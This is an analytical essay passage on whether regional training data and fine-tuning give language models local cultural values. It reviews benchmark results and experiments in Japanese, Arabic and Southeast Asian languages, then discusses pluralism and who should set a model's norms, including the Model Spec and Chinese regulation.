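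Some evidence supports the opposite view. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues simulated surveys in Arabic and English and found a closer match when the prompt was in a culture's dominant language and the model's pretraining suited that culture. The study used models from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Local text and local language can evidently help, but not reliably enough for a developer to assume they will.

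### What regional models do better

Regional models have had clearer success with cultural knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Swallow, a version of Llama further trained in Japanese, scored more than twice as high as the original on Japanese culture. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of inferences about Southeast Asian culture, reports that a version of Gemma adapted to the region always beat the original. One item requires knowing that Hokkien mee is a noodle dish. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter Arabic-centred model had the highest average on four benchmarks of Arabic culture, which cover facts, common sense, dialect and appropriate use of language.

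The most detailed recent results come from AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The developers further pretrained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models on Southeast Asian languages, reasoning, code and translations, then fine-tuned them. The table shows the models' cultural scores, where 0 is no better than random guessing.

| Language | Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-LION, 120B | Nemotron 3, 30B | SEA-LION, 30B |
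|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 45.4 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 50.3 |

The larger model improved in all seven languages, although it received only 33.5 billion tokens of further pretraining, against 150 billion for the smaller model. Its Filipino score rose about as much as its Indonesian score, yet the further pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. The fine-tuning did include some Filipino examples. The amount of local text therefore doesn't explain the pattern of gains very well. Better language skills probably explain part of it, since the larger model's score for following instructions in Tamil also nearly doubled.

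Most of these cultural scores come from SEA-NLI. The Filipino score also includes a test in which the model must write an appropriate response to an everyday situation, which is closer to ordinary use. Neither test measures whether the model shares Filipinos' views on religion or divorce.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did measure values, and they tested much newer models than the Indian study did. They asked 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete two values questionnaires and answer questions about concrete situations. They compared the responses with those of general models such as GPT-5.6, five regional models, and versions of Qwen3.5 that they had fine-tuned for particular countries. The regional models included Japan's LLM-jp-4, South Korea's EXAONE 4.5 and a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen.

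Telling a model which culture to represent improved the match in all three groups, but the models still matched substantially less well than small random samples of real people. The models' answers were also less varied than people's, and usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. One would expect this if models learn from text that states a community's norms more often than it records private disagreement.

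### A low score on Japanese stereotypes

One result from Japan looks like especially strong evidence against regional models. In *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), nine models chose the unbiased of two replies only 23% of the time on average (range 13% to 33%). Random guessing would give 50%, and native speakers scored 91%. The same models mostly scored between 50% and just over 80% on three Japanese tests adapted from English ones.

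The way the researchers built the test makes low scores likely. Native speakers wrote short conversations with one biased and one unbiased reply, then gave them to GPT-4o. They could revise each conversation up to three times, and kept it only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. GPT-4o therefore failed every item at the time of selection, and a model with similar biases would fail most of them too. The finished test has 152 conversations, each presented in eight ways. Its scores show that the nine models share many of GPT-4o's weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the models give biased replies to ordinary users.

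The test also provides little evidence about the effect of Japanese training. Three of the nine models are ordinary versions of Qwen2.5, from China, and two others are Swallow models built on Llama 3.1. Shiotani and colleagues did not compare the Swallow models with the original Llama.

A model could even score low because it learned Japanese attitudes too well. In one item, a user called Toshiki Sato wants to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply suggests greeting the student in English, and the unbiased reply suggests Japanese. The biased reply assumes that white foreigners speak English, a stereotype a model could learn from Japanese text. A model that avoids this stereotype is fairer, but not necessarily closer to average Japanese opinion.

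### Why local-language text may carry foreign values

One explanation for the Indian results is that much of the "local" text was originally English. Agarwal and colleagues found that almost every Indian model relied on instruction data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the original model's pretraining data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra had machine-translated English instructions into Indian languages.

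Text written by local people can also be about foreign things. For *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of nine Asian languages sorted names, foods and places into Asian and Western ones. Ordinary web pages in these languages, especially Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, contained many Western foods and first names. The researchers also gave four multilingual models sentences from social media with a gap to fill. Even when the sentence called for an Asian item, the models rated Western items as more likely in 30–40% of cases. This is consistent with Sahu and colleagues' finding that adding languages to a dataset soon stops raising its share of cultural text.

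Later training may also undo the effect of local text. SEA-LION was trained to imitate a larger NVIDIA model, which scored its answers word by word. AI Singapore then merged the new weights with those of NVIDIA's own versions. Both steps help to preserve general skills, but they could also bring back the original models' preferences. The published scores don't show whether this happened, because they don't include a values survey. Even a developer who starts from a local base model can introduce foreign preferences by fine-tuning it on a foreign model's answers. Later training may also partly explain why Qwen, a Chinese model, matched Chinese respondents so poorly in the Colorado study.

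Tests may miss a change in a model's values or suggest one that didn't occur. A model can score better on a test of local knowledge by learning what Hokkien mee is, without changing its views, and a survey may miss changes in how it behaves. Among people, someone who rates tradition highly in general may still put independence first when their daughter chooses a career. Yao and colleagues used people's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values the same people would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

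### Japanese norms in English and Western norms in Japanese

To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary language and content independently. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, did this with two collections of short sentences labelled as morally wrong or acceptable. People in Japan wrote and labelled one, and people in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled the other. Jinnai translated each collection into the other's language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 examples.

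Jinnai then used direct preference optimisation to train adapters for three Japanese models. CALM2 and llm-jp had been trained from scratch on Japanese and English, while Swallow was Llama 2 with further pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. The table shows accuracy on new Japanese sentences with Japanese labels.

| Training data | CALM2 7B | llm-jp 13B | Swallow 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
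| Japanese judgments in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgments in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western judgments in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western judgments in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

All three models scored higher with Japanese judgments in English than with Western judgments in Japanese, by 19 points for CALM2, 7 for llm-jp and less than one for Swallow. CALM2 and llm-jp also did worse with Western judgments translated into Japanese than with the same judgments in English. All three models did best with Japanese judgments in Japanese, so the local language still helped when the content was local too.

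Before this training, all three models scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7%, so even pretraining from scratch on a large amount of Japanese text had not given CALM2 or llm-jp an advantage. They may have scored lower partly because they didn't understand the task well. CALM2's accuracy rose to 72.1% after Jinnai trained it on ordinary requests translated from English, with preferences from a scoring model that had seen very little Japanese.

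The test sentences came from the same project as the Japanese training sentences, so they share a style and range of subjects, even in translation. This also gives the Japanese collection an advantage unrelated to morality. The small difference for Swallow is another reason not to treat the result as a general rule.

A larger experiment in Arabic suggests the same conclusion. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built ArabPref, a dataset that pairs preferred and discouraged behaviour in 22 Arab countries. On alcohol, for example, the preferred answers range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. The training set has 15,530 pairs in English and the same pairs in Arabic.

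Before preference optimisation, Jais-adapted 7B, a model adapted to Arabic, scored 3.40 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness in Arabic, while the general model Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.89. Preference optimisation on ArabPref raised Jais to 4.24 and Qwen to 4.01. The language of the preference pairs mattered little. Training on the English pairs alone gave slightly higher overall scores for answers in Arabic than training on the Arabic pairs alone for Jais (4.20 against 4.14), Qwen (4.10 against 3.96) and Llama 3.1 8B (3.17 against 3.08).

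Liang and colleagues also tried PALM, a collection of Arabic instructions curated by native speakers. Supervised fine-tuning on it lowered Jais's appropriateness score to 3.26 and Qwen's to 3.36. The same method with ArabPref and the Arabic part of CARE raised the scores to 4.42 and 3.94, respectively. Evidently, local authorship was not enough, and the examples also had to show the behaviour that the developer wanted to change.

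ArabPref also has weaknesses. Its source material was in English and included travel blogs and embassies' advice to travellers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the preference pairs. Native speakers checked the test questions, but these came from the same sources, so the test favours models trained on ArabPref. GPT-4o scored the responses. On multiple-choice questions in Arabic, the same preference training raised accuracy by less than one point for both Jais and Qwen. Larger general models did better without this training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 4.87 for appropriateness in Arabic.

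These results show that adding more text in a language doesn't reliably give a model the values of that language's speakers. Choosing text for its cultural content worked in both experiments that varied content and language separately, but those experiments trained already pretrained models on explicit judgments about behaviour. Stories and news reports convey norms less directly and may have less effect.

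Asking local people which answers they prefer may not teach a model local values either. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people in the PRISM project gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the values in the answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer who wants to teach local values may have to ask people directly which considerations should come first, as Yao and colleagues did.

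A regional programme could test whether local pretraining data produces local values by training three copies of one base model on equal amounts of different text. The first copy would get local writing about local life, the second local writing about other subjects, and the third translated text. All three would then get the same fine-tuning, with no answers from a foreign model. If only the first copy moved towards local people's answers, both in surveys and in concrete situations, the programme would know to pay for local writing about local life.

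## Whose norms should apply when cultures disagree

Even if a regional programme found text that moved a model towards local people's values, those people would still disagree with each other. The programme would have to decide whether the model should take sides and, if so, whose values it should express. The clinic in Lima has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) separates three things people might mean when they ask a model to respect different values. These became the three modes of *Modular Pluralism*. To see how they differ, suppose a woman asks a clinic's chatbot how to tell her mother about a cancer diagnosis.

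An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question and no others. It might explain that some families tell the patient everything at once, that others let a relative hear the news first, and that a doctor can ask the patient how much she wants to know. Somebody has to define the set of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined set can lead to false balance, where a model gives a weak position the same standing as a strong one. If the set is too narrow, the model leaves out a view that millions of people hold.

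A steerable model adopts a perspective when someone specifies it, such as that of a Catholic family in Peru. Most attempts to make a model answer as a person from a given country aim at this kind of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a change in the output doesn't prove the model represents the perspective faithfully. A model that mentions rosaries whenever the prompt names Peru has responded to the instruction but may still be wrong about what Peruvian Catholics think a patient should hear.

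*Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines how well models follow organisations' own decision processes. In one of its domains, models had similar accuracy in their final answers but very different scores for following the process. A clinic could therefore be misled by a model that gives the answers the clinic wants on test questions, but reaches them for other reasons and would handle new questions differently.

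A distributional model gives each answer as often as a stated population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer, g the group, M the model and H the people. Surveys can only estimate how people in a group answer. If 1,000 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. With 50 people it is about 7 points, so small minorities are the hardest groups to match.

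Matching a distribution of answers helps a researcher simulate a survey. It makes little sense for the woman in Lima, because the model would sometimes advise her to tell her mother and sometimes to keep quiet.

### What each correction can deliver

Data curation helps most with Overton pluralism, since a model can't present an answer it was never exposed to. But later training may be enough if the model has already learned the answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present a range of views, without the community models and summarising model that *Modular Pluralism* uses. Ordinary training may also help a little. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a suggestion that long answers tend to include several perspectives anyway.

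Curating the training data could also bring a model closer to the opinions of one population, because base models already reflect the opinions in their pretraining text to some extent. But a single mix of data can match only one distribution of opinions. If a developer weighted the text to match world opinion, the model would not match opinion in Peru or Denmark, and later fine-tuning would probably remove much of the variety of opinion.

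Domain correction provides a fixed version of the steerable kind. The clinic picks the perspective once, and every patient gets it without asking. A correction could instead train the chatbot to set out several options, if raters preferred such answers, but most published corrections reward the answer that best fits one culture. A survey company could train an adapter to reproduce the spread of opinion in one country, but it would have to train on the whole spread, as the Colorado researchers did, and not just the most common answer.

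A single adaptable model could in principle do all three, but it would have to work out what sort of answer the user wants as well as which culture's norms apply.

### Two groups and one answer

A small calculation shows what balancing the data can and can't do. Suppose 90% of group A would answer yes to a question, and 10% of group B would. Assume that the model simply reproduces the average of its training data. If 80% of that data comes from A, the model answers yes with a probability of

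0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This misses A's rate by 0.16 and B's by 0.64. With equal amounts of data from each group, the model says yes half the time and misses both rates by 0.40. Balancing the data splits the error evenly, but the total stays at 0.80 because moving the model towards B's rate moves it away from A's by the same amount.

| Situation | Model says yes | Error for A | Error for B | Total |
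|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the data from A | 74% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Balanced data | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 80% from A, and the model always gives the likelier answer | 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model identifies the group correctly 90% of the time | 82% for A, 18% for B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Model always knows the group | 90% for A, 10% for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row relaxes the assumption about averages. Fine-tuning often makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, and in the extreme case B's members almost never get the answer most of them would give. The last two rows show why supporters of a single adaptable model emphasize context. Only information about who is asking brings the total below 0.80. Even an imperfect guess helps a great deal, though one that was right only half the time would bring the total back to 0.80.

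The calculation also shows that balanced data isn't obviously fairer. If A also makes up 80% of users, the average error per user is about 0.26 (0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64) with the unbalanced data and 0.40 with balanced data. Balancing therefore suits a developer who wants to treat groups equally but may not suit one who wants to treat users equally.

Preference optimisation can run into the same problem, since a developer usually pools everyone's ratings. *Whose Alignment?* notes that pooled preferences may produce a single consensus system of values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a "tyranny of the average" and one alternative, Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples of its preferences. This requires far fewer resources than maintaining a separate model for every population, but someone still has to specify which group the user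 belongs to.

### The power of a few developers

Critics of central curation worry about who would choose the mix of training data. OpenAI writes in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. If the rest rely on a handful of suppliers, a few teams of engineers whom nobody in Mozambique or Peru elected could decide how much those countries count in the models used in schools, hospitals and offices across the world.

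OpenAI sets out many of its choices in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within those applications and boundaries.

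Every instruction has a level of authority. Root rules are the highest level, and nobody can override them during a conversation. The next levels, in descending order, are rules that only OpenAI can change, rules that developers can change and rules that users can change. Guidelines are the lowest level, and context can override them without an explicit request. A default such as whose holidays to use in an example would presumably be a guideline, so a user who mentions Diwali could change it without knowing it existed.

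OpenAI doesn't want its models to use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. In March 2026, the company said that this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is sensible, but OpenAI can't avoid the role completely, because it has to decide which moral questions are open.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to generally present laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives without taking a stance when someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, but to answer clearly that slavery is wrong when someone asks whether slavery should be legal. Almost everyone would agree with both examples, but somebody at OpenAI has to decide how the model should answer all the questions in between, such as whether parents may hit their children or whether a couple may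 divorce.

Neutral answers need a reference population too. OpenAI told the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance of divorce or euthanasia varies from place to place, so an answer that looks balanced in Amsterdam may look lopsided in Manila. The instruction resembles Overton pluralism, and both still leave the developer to decide whose opinions determine what counts as reasonable.

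The 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec added a default that the model should follow relevant social and professional norms. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that the model should consider people who appear in the work or rely on its results, as well as the user. Where those norms allow several reasonable approaches that the user is likely to want to compare, the model should briefly set out the important trade-offs. This default could suit the clinic's chatbot well, but it is harder to apply when a Turkish family is talking to a nurse in Hamburg, because the family and the hospital may follow different norms and both are relevant.

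OpenAI at least publishes its rules, so critics can dispute them, but they can't dispute the proportions in a secret training set, which may have just as much influence on what a model treats as normal.

### The power of governments, employers and majorities

Fine-tuning domain by domain spreads the power to decide which norms apply among more people, but users may not have chosen those people. If the norms depend on the chatbot's role, someone still has to define that role, and it is usually whoever pays for the chatbot.

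An example in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec illustrates the risk. A developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI accepts this, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally gives developers wide latitude because it expects overly restrictive ones to lose customers to competitors. Competition may protect someone who can choose among ten shopping apps, but it offers little protection to a patient at the only clinic in town, an employee who has to use the company's assistant, or a pupil whose school supplies the tutor.

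Governments are also becoming customers. OpenAI has been piloting a localised version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, based on local curricula and teaching methods, and is exploring pilots with other countries. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and a fairly rich government. Many languages with far more speakers are spoken mainly in poorer countries, and those speakers may wait longest if localisation depends on a state or company that can pay for it. A bank in Singapore, for example, can afford local raters more easily than a clinic in rural Mozambique can. One pilot can't show that poorer countries will wait longest, and a small country with good digital services is a natural place to start.

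China shows how a state can use curation and correction together. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations, such as universities and companies, that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of values, and must not generate content that undermines national unity. They must also act to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region and other characteristics, including when they select training data.

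The Measures cover every stage where a developer might make a cultural correction. Providers have to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data and write clear rules for the people who label it. When they discover illegal content, they must remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report it. If inspectors ask, providers must explain where the data came from and how they labelled it. Regulators can also arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which makes it harder for users to turn to those services for different defaults.

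In principle, the demand for diverse data supports the same aim as curation, though it may conflict with the demand for unity. An essay by a member of an ethnic minority who wants more self-government would make a dataset more diverse, but a cautious provider could easily leave it out as a threat to the state.

A draft Chinese national standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, part of the government's *Cybersecurity Technology* series, makes the order of priorities clearer. Its appendix lists content that violates socialist core values as the first risk and discriminatory content as the second. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the draft, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule. The government issued the final standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found the full text in public when it published its translation.

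Some rules cover which cultural content to include as well as which to forbid. China's draft rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, called for training data that reflects "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicts that companies will have trouble turning this into concrete steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that they ban content that violates socialist core values.

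It is unclear how far rules like these change a model's values. Nguyen and Ahmad found Chinese models in the same self-expressive half of the cultural map as Western ones, and Qwen was a poor match for Chinese survey answers on religion. The rules may affect which subjects a chatbot avoids more than they make its ordinary advice more Chinese. A model that researchers download may also behave differently from the public service that the same company runs under the rules.

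### Minorities within countries and stereotypes

Most cultural corrections treat each country as a single unit, which usually benefits the majority. In the example above, one person in ten in group A would answer no. That person would still get a yes nine times out of ten from a model that matched A's spread of answers perfectly, and every time from a model that always gave A's most common answer. A correction can therefore improve the average for a country while repeatedly failing the same people.

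If a model learns that a user lives in Indonesia and assumes she is Muslim, it will be right about most Indonesians and wrong about most people in Bali, who are Hindu. A user in Bali might find a neutral answer less annoying than a confident one written for someone in Jakarta. A Balinese adapter would help her but not her Muslim neighbours, and the developer could keep dividing the population into smaller groups for a long time without reaching individuals.

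According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Model Spec says that users who want answers from one point of view have to request them, and that the model shouldn't guess at such a wish in order to please. 日本時事新聞 also reports that the model should distinguish between what a user has told it and what it has inferred. If the model follows these rules, a secular customer in Riyadh, for example, shouldn't be offered only Islamic loans.

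Using a default until the user says otherwise puts the work on people whose views differ from it. They have to explain their religion or family customs before they get a suitable answer, while people who share the default views don't. It seems reasonable to accept weaker evidence for low-stakes adjustments than for personal ones. A model can answer a person writing from Lima as if she uses Peruvian sockets, because a mistake is easy to correct. It should have better evidence before answering as if she wants her brothers to help decide on her medical treatment.

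Even a respectful answer can make a culture seem more united than it is. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a question about the jirga, a traditional council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI rejects the answer that modern courts should probably replace jirgas, and approves one explaining that jirgas are locally trusted and accessible, and that some of their rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or international human rights standards.

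This answer is much better than the rejected one, but it makes the criticism sound as if it came from the capital or from abroad. A woman who lives under a jirga's ruling and objects to it belongs to the culture as much as the elders do. An answer that mentioned local critics would be more accurate, and the model would need text or judgments from people like her to write one. A developer who recruits only community leaders as raters is unlikely to get such material.

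### Communities that refuse to share their texts

Some communities may not want their missing texts added to the training data, although curators tend to treat missing text as a gap to fill. These communities might regard certain stories, songs or ceremonies as private, expect outsiders to profit from the material, or fear that a government will use it to identify them.

Existing rules mostly protect individuals and copyright holders. Under China's Interim Measures, a provider needs a person's consent, or another legal basis, to train a model on that person's information. The government's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) standard on basic safety requirements adds detailed procedures to keep out personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given intense competition among Chinese AI companies.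 The draft rules on human-like services also required separate consent before companies used people's conversations for training, and Geopolitechs thought this would make such data almost impossible to obtain.

None of these protections covers a funeral song that has no known author and contains nobody's personal details. A village might consider the song its own, but it has no copyright. One villager could also consent to record it for a dataset while the others object. To ask for the community's permission, the developer has to know who can speak for it, which again raises the problem of elders and dissenters.

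A community has more power to refuse the use of its texts when it corrects a model itself. If it trains its own adapter, or runs a small community model of the kind *Modular Pluralism* uses, it doesn't have to give its texts to a developer and can delete the weights if it changes its mind. After pretraining, a developer can remove a text from the dataset but can't reliably remove what the model learned from it without retraining the model. This is a strong practical argument for local correction, at least for communities that have the money and skills to do it.

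Refusal has a drawback too, because the model will still get questions about the community, and if its only material comes from tourists, missionaries or officials, it will answer from their point of view. Liang and colleagues' Arabic data drew partly on travel blogs and embassy advice, even though plenty of Arabs write about their own customs. A developer could respect a refusal by training the model to say that it knows little and to refer people to sources the community has approved. The developer shouldn't replace the missing text with another model's imitation of it.

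### What no local correction should change

A clinic in Lima may change who is in the room when a doctor explains a drug, but not the dose. OpenAI similarly promises, in its February 2026 post on localisation, that local versions of ChatGPT may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI says that if the law makes ChatGPT leave something out, it should tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It should also identify anything it has added.

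It isn't clear how far the rule lets a model adapt to local values. The same post describes a locally relevant system as one that reflects "cultural norms and values". Suppose people in Jakarta and Copenhagen ask whether couples should live together before they marry. If the model gave more space in Jakarta to the arguments most Indonesians accept, the balance of the answer would change even though the facts stayed the same. A strict reading of the rule would allow little more than different examples and a different tone, while a looser reading would let a government ask for much more.

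To protect rights, OpenAI relies mainly on what it calls red-line principles. These rule out using its models, including versions it makes with governments, for persecution, mass surveillance, targeted exclusion and other serious harms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 Model Spec with the previous version and found these principles unchanged.

The red lines cover the worst abuses but don't settle most cultural disagreements. Advice that a woman should get her parents' permission before taking a job abroad could discourage her from using a freedom the law gives her, even though it isn't persecution. The clinic could explain local expectations and add that the decision is legally hers. This would leave the facts and her rights unchanged, although some parents would object.

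OpenAI's stricter limits on localisation apply to the products it sells directly to consumers. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow these limits but didn't require them to, so the limits might not cover the clinic's chatbot. It also made an exception for legal compliance. The rule that no topic is off limits, which OpenAI illustrates with the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, was a guideline, the only level of rule that localisation could override. The rules on objectivity and honesty ranked higher and would also count against hiding the massacre, but none of these rules would be certain to hold if a law required its omission.

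Other developers have started to publish similar documents. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. So far, companies mostly decide for themselves whose norms to follow, within the laws that apply to them.

It is hard to name anyone who should clearly choose a model's norms instead of the company that builds it. An elected government has more right than a company to speak for its citizens, but minorities may need protection from that government. An international body could defend a common list of rights, but its members might agree only on wording vague enough for each to interpret as it liked. Local organisations know their users best, but they may also be the ones imposing norms on them.

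Splitting the authority would reduce these risks. The developer could set a short public list of facts and rights that no customer can change. The organisation that runs a local version could publish its changes, and users could ask to see the uncorrected answer. A patient in Lima could then find out whether advice to consult her family came from the clinic or from the original model. Outsiders would still have to test the models, because OpenAI acknowledges that the models it sells do not yet fully follow its Spec.
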